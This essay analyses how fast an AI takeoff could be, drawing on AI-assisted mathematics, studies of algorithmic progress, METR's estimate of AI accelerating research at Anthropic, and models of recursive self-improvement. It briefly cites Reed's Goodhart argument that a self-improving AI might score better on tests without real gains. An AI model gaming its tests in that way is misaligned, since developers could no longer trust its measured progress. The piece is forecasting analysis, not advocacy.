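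On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. That would be a remarkable record for a mathematician, and it is enough to produce many new results if failures can be reliably discarded.

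Six weeks later, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

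This is the strongest evidence that AI can acquire deep knowledge quickly. In principle, mathematics resembles Go. A short program could list every possible proof from shortest to longest, checking each one until it found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof could therefore be described in hardly more space than the hypothesis itself. But the program would run for an absurdly long time, and mathematicians using the best existing methods had failed to find a proof for more than a century and a half. An AI has now done much of that deep computation, or found a way around it.

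But these models had already learned definitions, techniques and a sense of which approaches were worth trying from the human mathematical literature, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of the game. Alpöge also directed the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The results are therefore better evidence about AI systems with access to existing human knowledge than about isolated ones.

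A checked proof can also be hard to learn from. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Others are still checking a 900-page proof that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo drafted without AI. If it is correct, Claude's proof was probably much longer than necessary. AI can apparently prove a result before anyone has found the compact ideas that would make it useful elsewhere.

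### Reed's case for slow learning

Williams suggests that the skills needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. In May, Reed (2026) had argued for a similar view in detail in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed expects AI to automate AI research but denies that this would rapidly make it superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep scoring better on tests, but might not get much better at the work the tests are supposed to represent.

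Reed's first premise is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI abilities are very uneven, and Reed thinks this is because models become good at whatever their developers let them practise. Companies buy practice tasks that engineers build one at a time, and an engineer may spend a week correcting a single weakness. Companies would have little reason to pay for this if learning carried over easily from one task to another.

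Practice at one skill carries over to others somewhat better than Reed suggests. Moonshot's Kimi model made most of its later improvement at hacking even when it trained without the security tasks, though it still practised programming. But nobody has shown that practising programming makes a model much better at negotiating.

The second premise is that, for most jobs, AI companies have no records of people doing the work. Programming is an exception, because the code that programmers put on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. A model may write convincingly about board game strategy without being able to win, because its training rewarded plausible advice.

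The comparison with StarCraft II supports this premise. AlphaStar had 971,000 games to imitate because StarCraft II automatically records every action. At about ten minutes per game, that is about 162,000 hours of play. No public collection of surgical recordings is nearly as complete, but a group of hospitals with 100 operating theatres, each in use for 1,600 hours a year, could film about as many hours in one year. Film would miss how hard the surgeon presses, though surgical robots can record the movements of their instruments. The records are missing in surgery mostly because nobody has collected and shared them. An AI company would still need hospitals and patients to agree to this, which supports Reed's view that progress will depend on the outside world.

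Reed's third premise is that simulation can't replace these records, because an AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether a simulation of it is any good. Even programming has this problem. Reed cites a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic tests. The tests check that the code works, but maintainers also care whether it is clear and fits the rest of the project. If tests miss that much in programming, an AI is unlikely to learn how to win a real election from a simulated one.

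This argument works well for elections but poorly for subjects whose basic laws we know. Engineers already simulate circuits and airflow over wings well enough to reject most bad designs before building anything. They still build prototypes because the simulations leave things out, but they need far fewer.

### Hayek and knowledge that doesn't exist yet

Reed's last premise, which he admits is more speculative, is that some of the necessary information exists only after people in a market have acted. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that a central planner could not run an economy well because millions of people each hold a little of the relevant knowledge. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers all over the world then use less tin because the higher price shows that it is scarcer, even though hardly any of them have heard of the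 mine.

Reed applies this to AI. Customers may not know whether they want a product until they see it, so their reactions can't be in any training data. A more capable simulator wouldn't help, because the reactions it would need to copy don't exist yet. Reed compares this to spending weeks on a plan for a complicated board game, then watching it fail within minutes because of the other players' choices.

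However, Hayek was arguing against replacing the market, and an AI that ran a company would only have to compete in it. Human managers can't know in advance how customers will react either. The AI could see the same prices they do, and it would be superhuman if it guessed better or corrected its mistakes sooner. Feedback is also fast in some markets. An online shop can show two versions of a page to thousands of people in the morning and know by evening which one sells more. Given Reed's premise, an AI probably couldn't get a business right the first time without contact with customers, but it could still learn to run one in less time than a person would need.

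### Sample efficiency, learning on the job and many copies

A common reply to Reed is that AI will eventually need far less data. People can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, so current models clearly waste most of their training data. Reed answers that past gains in data efficiency seem to have come mainly from better data, and that efficiency is useless when there is no data at all. The second point is true but applies to few jobs. An AI that needs only ten examples could get them from a short trial with one customer, while one that needs a million may never get enough. AI would still need experience, but greater efficiency could make that experience much easier to get.

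An AI could also leave the data centre with few practical skills and learn on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could perfect such an AI, because they would need a varied set of real problems to compare learning methods. This seems too pessimistic, since they could keep a programming language, a branch of mathematics and a dozen games out of the training data, then see which method learns them fastest. AlphaZero's method worked on three different games, and the human brain can learn industrial design although evolution never tested it on that. It is still unclear whether a method that learns games and mathematics quickly would also learn quickly to deal with people, who give vague feedback and change their behaviour in response to the AI.

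Reed does not discuss what happens if many copies of one AI pool their experience in a shared model. Suppose a skill takes n practice cases of length t, and N copies work at once. Suppose it also takes r rounds of acting, seeing the results and adjusting, with a delay d before the results of each round arrive. The total time is then roughly:

T = nt/N + rd

One surgeon would need 30,000 hours to perform 10,000 three-hour operations, but a thousand copies of an AI with robotic bodies could do them in 30 hours. If the copies need ten rounds of operating and learning from the results, and the important complications appear within 30 days, they must also wait 300 days. If they want to learn which technique keeps patients alive for five years, ten rounds take 50 years, however many copies there are. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, played its 4.9 million games in 196 batches of 25,000, or one batch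 about every 22 minutes.

More copies shrink only the first term of the formula. Better thinking can reduce r by getting more out of each round, and can sometimes reduce d by finding an early sign that predicts the final result. Doctors do this when they measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long the patient lives. But early signs can mislead, and finding out which ones are reliable takes a long study.

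Copies also need something to practise on. Reed considers whether an AI company could build its own factories and fit workers with cameras and motion sensors. The company could then gather experience without persuading customers to share their data, but this would be expensive, and the experience would still accumulate only as fast as a real factory operates. Reed adds that jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them, so existing records might not show how to do the new work.

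### When testing becomes the bottleneck

There is some evidence that delays in testing already limit what AI can do for science. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average they said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

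A longer backlog doesn't mean science has slowed down, since scientists may be doing as many experiments as before while having more ideas. The survey also relies on their own estimates. But the pattern is what you would expect if thinking has become faster and experiments have not. If experiments take up 60% of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project still goes less than 1.7 times as fast.

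Choosing better experiments can raise that limit. Claude's designs for the protein RBX1 succeeded far more often than those in an open competition, so an AI with better judgement could learn the same thing from far fewer experiments. It would still need some experiments, unless existing data already contained the answer.

Fields differ enormously in how soon they show whether an attempt succeeded, and at what cost. The waits and costs below are rough.

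| Field | What decides whether an attempt succeeded | Typical wait | Cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules | A minute in self-play | Almost nothing |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Seconds to hours | Low |
| Programming | Automatic tests, then maintainers and users | Seconds for tests, weeks or months for the rest | Low |
| Online sales | Customers' purchases | Hours to days | Low |
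| Protein design | Laboratory measurements | Weeks | Moderate |
| Chip design | Simulation, then a manufactured chip | Days for simulation, months for the chip | Millions of dollars for an advanced chip |
| Surgery | The patient's recovery | Weeks to years | High, and a mistake can kill |
| New medicines | Clinical trials | Years | Very high |
| National strategy | Events | Years to decades | Very high, and nobody can repeat the attempt |

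AI should most easily surpass human experts in the fields near the top, where it can try things, fail and try again quickly. Near the bottom, it can still quickly acquire what people have written down or are willing to demonstrate. For example, a surgical AI would not have to rediscover that surgeons should wash their hands. Premise 6 of the argument for a fast takeoff, that the knowledge an AI lacks is compressible or quick to acquire, is therefore fairly plausible for matching experts where good records exist. It is much less plausible for surpassing them where each new lesson takes years.

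A field can also move up the table. Checking a long mathematical proof used to take human referees months or years. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form a computer can check takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, translating the 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI translated them in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and 17 hours on many computers is not the same as 17 hours of one person's work, but the time saved is still very large.

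AI could acquire missing expertise quickly in mathematics because a proof contains everything needed to check it. Chip designers can check some of their work in simulators because they know the physics of a circuit well. Medicine has no simulator of a whole patient that could replace a clinical trial, and building one would first require many measurements of real patients, some taken over years.

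## Does AI research itself depend on a few insights or on many details?

To start an intelligence explosion, an AI would only have to be good at AI research. Because it could improve AI, it could learn medicine, chip design and other fields later, with better tools for learning them. In their debate, Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to need about ten major insights, while Hanson expected it to need thousands.

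Recent estimates are even further apart. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI would need between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. He says the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

A thousand AI researchers working at human speed would do 30 person-years of work in 11 days, but they would need a thousand years to do a million person-years. If Byrnes is right, a dozen people could finish the research in under three years, so takeoff could be fast even if AI never helped. If the research takes millions of person-years, only an enormous AI workforce could make takeoff fast.

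### Why Byrnes expects so little work

Byrnes thinks the hard part comes before the first impressive results. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but he expects this to limit how far they can go beyond human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far stronger takes little more.

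He also challenges people who expect slow progress to name a bottleneck that would let the new kind of AI do impressive things, yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one.

Byrnes rules out computing power as a bottleneck on AI research because he guesses that a single gaming chip would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, perhaps in a couple of weeks. His estimate of the research effort therefore depends heavily on his hardware estimate. If each serious experiment needed a large data centre for months, even a brilliant team would learn slowly.

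Language models are the best historical test, though Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to be different. GPT-3 was already impressive in 2020, and thousands of researchers have since put far more than 30 person-years into improving language models without reaching superintelligence. But this history doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a few ideas.

### Two changes behind most of the gain

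*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction from 2012 to 2023. The estimate is inferred from the performance of hundreds of past models, so it doesn't show whether the reduction came from a few big improvements or many small ones.

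To measure individual improvements, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the modern components each made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying all the gains together predicted that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. It was only 7.9 times as efficient, because the effects of some improvements overlapped. Including published estimates for other changes brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

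This seems to be because some improvements matter more in larger models. An LSTM reads a passage one word at a time, while a transformer can directly relate every word to the others. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If the trend holds at larger scales, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale used in 2017 and several hundred-fold by 2023.

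The other change that mattered more at scale was to the balance between parameters and text. An influential 2020 paper had recommended putting too much computation into extra parameters and too little into extra text, and researchers at DeepMind corrected this in 2022.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| More text for each parameter | 3.7× | 16% |
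| Smaller improvements combined | 2.6× | 12% |
| All of these | about 3,360× | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each share is the logarithm of that gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain (for example, log 352 is 72% of log 3,360). Two changes account for 88% of the total, which looks much more like Yudkowsky's ten insights than Hanson's thousands.

However, this conclusion rests on a very long extrapolation. Anson Ho, who worked on the earlier estimate, notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the experiments used about 100,000 times less computation than the models they are supposed to explain. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in trends is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. But their study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

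The count also depends on what you call one insight. The transformer combined attention, a technique other researchers had introduced three years earlier, with methods from several other groups, so you could count it as one idea or as half a dozen.

### Good ideas may need bigger computers

An idea that works best at large scale may be worth little until someone builds a larger computer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two formulas. Economists and forecasters usually assume something like:

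C = A × T

Here C is the model's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computation used to train it. An extreme alternative is:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, both formulas give a capability of 100. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000 without adding computation, the usual formula gives 10,000, but the alternative still gives 100. Under the alternative, the better algorithms have their full effect only when T also reaches 1,000. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, but to the extent that the alternative is right, automated researchers could have a brilliant idea and still have to wait for more chips.

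Such ideas are also hard to find. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change can look unimpressive in a small test, or even make a small model worse, and still be very valuable at scale. So even if a few insights are enough, a small team might think of the right design, test it on the hardware it can afford, and give up on it.

The past may be a poor guide here, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found ideas suited to large computers because their computers kept growing. If their hardware had stayed the same, they might have looked harder for ideas that helped at that size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that ideas that need large computers can support plausible arguments both for and against an explosion driven by software alone. One argument for it is that AI companies already have huge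 data centres, so the next such idea might be useful as soon as they find it.

### How much of the progress is better data?

Ho's best guess is that all software improvements combined, including better training data, now reduce the computation needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Ho finds such rates hard to reconcile with how little model architectures have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar architectures, but they came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly reduction implies that the computation needed fell about a million-fold between them.

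The title of a forum post, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, summarises the researcher Beren Millidge's explanation. Developers used to train models on almost uncurated web pages. They now filter the pages, choose the mixture carefully, pay experts to write new material and use large models to generate more. Distillation can also make training look extremely efficient. Ho mentions an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took only 3% as much computation to train, not counting the teacher's training.

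Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested Millidge's idea on small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and text and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

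The savings overlap more than those figures suggest. If they were independent, the combined saving from the newest text and recipe would be about 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, but base this on how the test scores add up, which is a different measure.

They also warn that their small models may exaggerate the value of carefully selecting training text, because a large model has room for mediocre text as well as good text. Much of the research on model design was meant to make larger training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a comparison of small models can't measure that benefit.

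The gains from better data partly support Hanson's view that minds depend mostly on content, since companies spend billions of dollars on expert-written material and practice tasks. But the makers of the best web collections chose pages using a small program trained to predict which ones would improve a model, and a few paragraphs could explain the method. Patel and Han mention a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could do this work by testing which selection of data produces the best model. Filtering couldn't give them facts that nobody had written down, however.

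### Many small improvements

Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. The original, by Yann LeCun and colleagues, took three days to train, while Karpathy's version took about 90 seconds on his laptop. Using modern training methods on the same data, he cut the error rate from about 4% to 1.6%. To do much better, he needed more data and a larger network with more computation. He told Patel that training methods, data, network size and computation all have to improve together.

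This supports Hanson in that no single improvement was enough. But Karpathy needed only a handful of changes to the algorithm, each taking a few lines of code. Those changes had taken researchers a long time to find, but he could make them quickly because he knew which of the thousands of ideas from the previous 33 years had worked.

Karpathy has also written nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. The original cost about $43,000 in 2019, or roughly 600 times as much. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) suggests how the saving might break down:

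6 (cheaper hardware) × 8 (better data) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software that uses the chips better) = 600

These factors are guesses, but they fit Byrnes's broader estimate that the efficiency of learning algorithms has improved less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer itself. He takes this as mild support for a sudden takeoff. He thinks that once researchers have the right basic idea, they soon get close to the best they can do with the data and hardware they have.

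By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find improvements, many worth a factor of about 1.2, some worth 2 and a few worth 10. He guessed that together they amount to a factor of about 4 a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and has trouble connecting them, so that it uses only 40% of their capacity instead of 60%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they might report a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider would see only that the company has more chips.

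Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, and Amodei can see improvements that his company keeps secret. Even if Byrnes is right about the accounting, the company needed the engineers' work to avoid losing a third of the computing power it usually got from each chip. His estimate also leaves out methods for handling long documents, following instructions and reasoning at length, because he couldn't express their value as an efficiency gain. Those methods did a lot to turn text predictors into useful researchers. So a few ideas may explain most of the *measured* efficiency, but turning them into the best current systems took a lot of detailed work.

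### How much of the research can AI do?

Detailed work need not be slow if AI can do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

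In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If people still led as much work as before, the work Claude led would have raised the total by about 35% (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the jobs Claude led may have been less important than the rest.

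METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at the results of the research instead. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

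METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's rate of model improvement has increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index that combines many tests (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the tests give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

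METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic has a separate threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, defined as at least twice the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that the company has crossed that threshold too. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

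If these estimates are roughly right, AI can speed up research substantially while still failing at many tasks that take a person an afternoon. This makes more sense if research includes many separate jobs than if it depends mainly on great ideas. Hanson's thousands of details would then be less of an obstacle than they seem, because thousands of agents could work on them at the same time.

The evidence has a large gap, however, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a few passages could do that, some of what Anthropic knows must be compact enough for rivals to copy. The tests mostly have clear answers, so they may be a poor measure of how good the models are at choosing what to study.

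### Separate skills or a general ability still rising?

OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring a training run than at writing code that serves models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such abilities "jagged" because models can match experts at difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Perhaps monitoring and writing serving code are separate skills, and the agents will stay bad at the second until someone trains them specifically for it. Or the agents may have one general ability that is high enough for monitoring but not yet for harder programming.

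If a general ability explains the gap, the odds of success on serving code (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) should rise at roughly the same rate as the overall odds. Between March and October, the overall odds rose from 23/77 to 46/54, or about 2.85-fold in seven months. The odds for serving code were 25/75. At that rate, the agents would reach 79% on that work after about 16 months, in early 2028. If their success rate on serving code stays near 25% while other scores rise, or jumps only after OpenAI builds practice tasks for that kind of code, separate skills would be the better explanation.

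One set of scores isn't enough to answer this question, and earlier examples support both answers. Moonshot's Kimi got much better at hacking without security tasks in its later training, but OpenAI's models failed at predicting protein shapes despite doing well at other protein tasks. AI research probably includes some skills that come with general ability and others that need their own data. Code for serving models may also be hard to learn because a mistake may not appear until thousands of users send requests at once. An agent that watches a training run, by contrast, often finds out within hours whether its warning was right.

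AI's weakest research skills could matter more than its average skill, because any work that people still have to do would limit the speed of research, as slow experiments do. One skill that is hard to automate could therefore hold back research for a while, but AI companies would then have the most reason to train that skill.

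## How fast would takeoff be under each answer?

If AI companies automate the rest of their own research, the speed of takeoff will depend on how soon the resulting AI can learn everything else. The amount of knowledge it has to store will hardly matter, because even large models can be copied quickly. A model with 7 billion parameters, enough for about 14 billion bits of knowledge, takes up about 7 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in under six seconds, and a model with a trillion parameters in about 13 minutes.

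Each human expert has to be trained separately. Training 1,000 surgeons for 10,000 hours each takes 10 million hours, and training another 1,000 takes as many again. If *a* is the effort needed to acquire a body of knowledge and *c* is the effort needed to copy it, *n* human experts require about *n* × *a*, while *n* copies of an AI require *a* + *n* × *c*. Incompressible knowledge may increase *a*, but an AI company has to acquire it only once, and *c* is close to zero. So incompressibility slows a takeoff only if the knowledge is also slow to acquire.

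If AI researchers are easy to copy, a research workforce could grow very quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI does all the research, efficiency improvements at today's pace would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for Moore's law, the steady doubling of chips' computing power. Keeping it going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and people take years to train. A company could increase its number of AI researchers 18-fold within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

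The copies might need a lot of compute at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the first AI to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Copying also adds labour without adding knowledge. If an AI lacks knowledge about kidney transplants, a thousand copies of it will too, and the AI still has to get that knowledge from somewhere the first time.

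### The part AI cannot speed up

Suppose AI can speed up a share p of the time it originally took to learn something, and makes that share s times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the result when s is 100 and the learning originally took ten years. The values of p are only illustrations, because nobody has measured p for a whole field.

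| Share of the time AI can speed up (p) | Overall speed-up | What ten years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 | 6 years |
| 80% | 4.8 | 2.1 years |
| 96% | 20 | 6 months |
| 99% | 50 | 2.4 months |

A takeoff that lasts months therefore requires AI to speed up nearly all of the process. Once most of the time is spent waiting, faster thinking helps little. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of the process (p) by a factor of 100 (s). Raising s to 1,000 raises the overall speed-up only from 4.81 to 4.98, and no value of s could take it past 5. But if researchers halved the slow part, perhaps by replacing some experiments with a good simulator, p would rise to 90% and the overall speed-up to 9.2, even with s still at 100.

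### Many fields at once

A person who wants to master several fields has to learn them one after another, so the waiting times add up. An AI company can have copies of a model learn different fields at the same time, so it waits only as long as the slowest field takes.

Suppose an AI needs two months each to learn 90 fields, a year each to learn nine more, and ten years to learn one last field. It would take 34 years to learn them one after another but only ten to learn them in parallel, and in parallel it would have mastered 99 of the 100 after the first year. Whether this counts as a fast takeoff depends on the definition. If takeoff requires the AI to beat experts at *everything*, it would take ten years, but the AI could probably transform much of the economy long before that.

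Learning 100 fields in parallel saves the company time but not money, because it still has to pay for the computation for each one. Some fields also depend on results from others. If a new treatment requires a new instrument, and the instrument requires a new material, three one-year projects will still take three years.

Even so, parallel learning weakens an argument in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* that takeoff would be extremely slow if minds are ensembles of narrow problem-solvers. The essay considers a predictor that earns money by betting on its own estimates, as an insurer does when it sets premiums. According to the essay's calculations, the value of each further improvement in accuracy falls exponentially. If getting better in one field doesn't help in any other, nothing offsets this decline. Strongly superhuman AI might then never appear, because people could earn more by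 investing in something else, such as energy.

For example, suppose successive improvements in one field are worth $500,000, $250,000, $125,000 and so on. Their total value never exceeds $1 million, however many there are. The essayist limits this result to fields that work like betting. In fields where the winner takes most of the reward, a small advantage in prediction can be worth a great deal. Intelligence also involves more than prediction.

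One commenter asked why an AI couldn't learn all the fields, especially since it can run in parallel. With 1,000 fields like the one in the example, the limit would be $1 billion instead of $1 million. Another commenter noted that the value of a bet depends on how much better you are than the person you bet against. If so, returns would rise steeply as an AI approached human ability and flatten only after the AI passed that level. An AI company would therefore have a strong incentive to reach and somewhat exceed human level in one field after another.

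The commenters are right that a lack of transfer doesn't by itself make takeoff slow. Learning everything costs more if the company has to pay for each field separately, but a rich company can pay for many fields at once. But their reply assumes that the AI has something to learn from in each field. If it has to wait years for clinical trials, learning law and accounting in the meantime won't make the trials finish sooner.

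### When research speeds itself up

So far s has been a fixed number, but AI that improves AI could make it grow. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined what would happen if AI replaced all human researchers who work on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed the same.

Its simplest example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, the four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows and eventually dies out.

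But if the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Taken literally, this series would fit infinitely many doublings into eight months. In reality, progress would slow as the software approached the best that the hardware allows.

Forethought summarises the balance in one number, r, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. (This r is unrelated to the earlier one, which stood for rounds of practice.) Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. The table applies this formula to ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement. Like Forethought's examples, it assumes that the first doubling takes a month, and it keeps r constant.

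| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Most of these figures count only gains in efficiency. After allowing for new abilities and other improvements, Forethought guesses that r is between 1 and 4.

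It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for their experiments each year, which would not happen with fixed hardware. In the table, that range corresponds to anything from 85 years to 3.3 months. The model therefore shows what takeoff speed depends on, but it can't yet predict that speed.

Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But they warn that experiments might well be a bottleneck. If the experiments needed to find better software grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion. Nobody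 outside the AI companies seems to know whether the experiments do grow that way.

Training time is another obstacle. With r at 2, the tenth doubling in the table would take less than a day and a half, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Forethought suggests using part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. It could also improve existing models without training new ones from scratch.

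In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens if there is a minimum generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. Only finitely many improvements would then fit into a year, so infinite growth in finite time would be impossible. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation may multiply the AI's ability by a larger factor than the last. Suppose a generation always takes three months and adds the square of the AI's current ability to that ability. Starting from 1, its ability would be 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the year.

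A minimum generation time therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, but it does give people fixed intervals in which to notice what is happening. The speed of takeoff then depends mainly on the size of each step. In examples like Ord's, the steps grow because a better AI can make bigger improvements. If each step depended mostly on collecting new facts, a better AI might not be able to make the next step much bigger.

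### Where domain knowledge enters the model

Ord observes that models like Forethought's mostly describe what he calls a "labour explosion". They track how many AI workers a fixed set of computers can run, but don't separately measure what those workers know. A thousandfold increase in efficiency would let a company's AIs do a thousand times as much thinking, but the increase alone wouldn't give any of them knowledge of how a new drug affects the liver.

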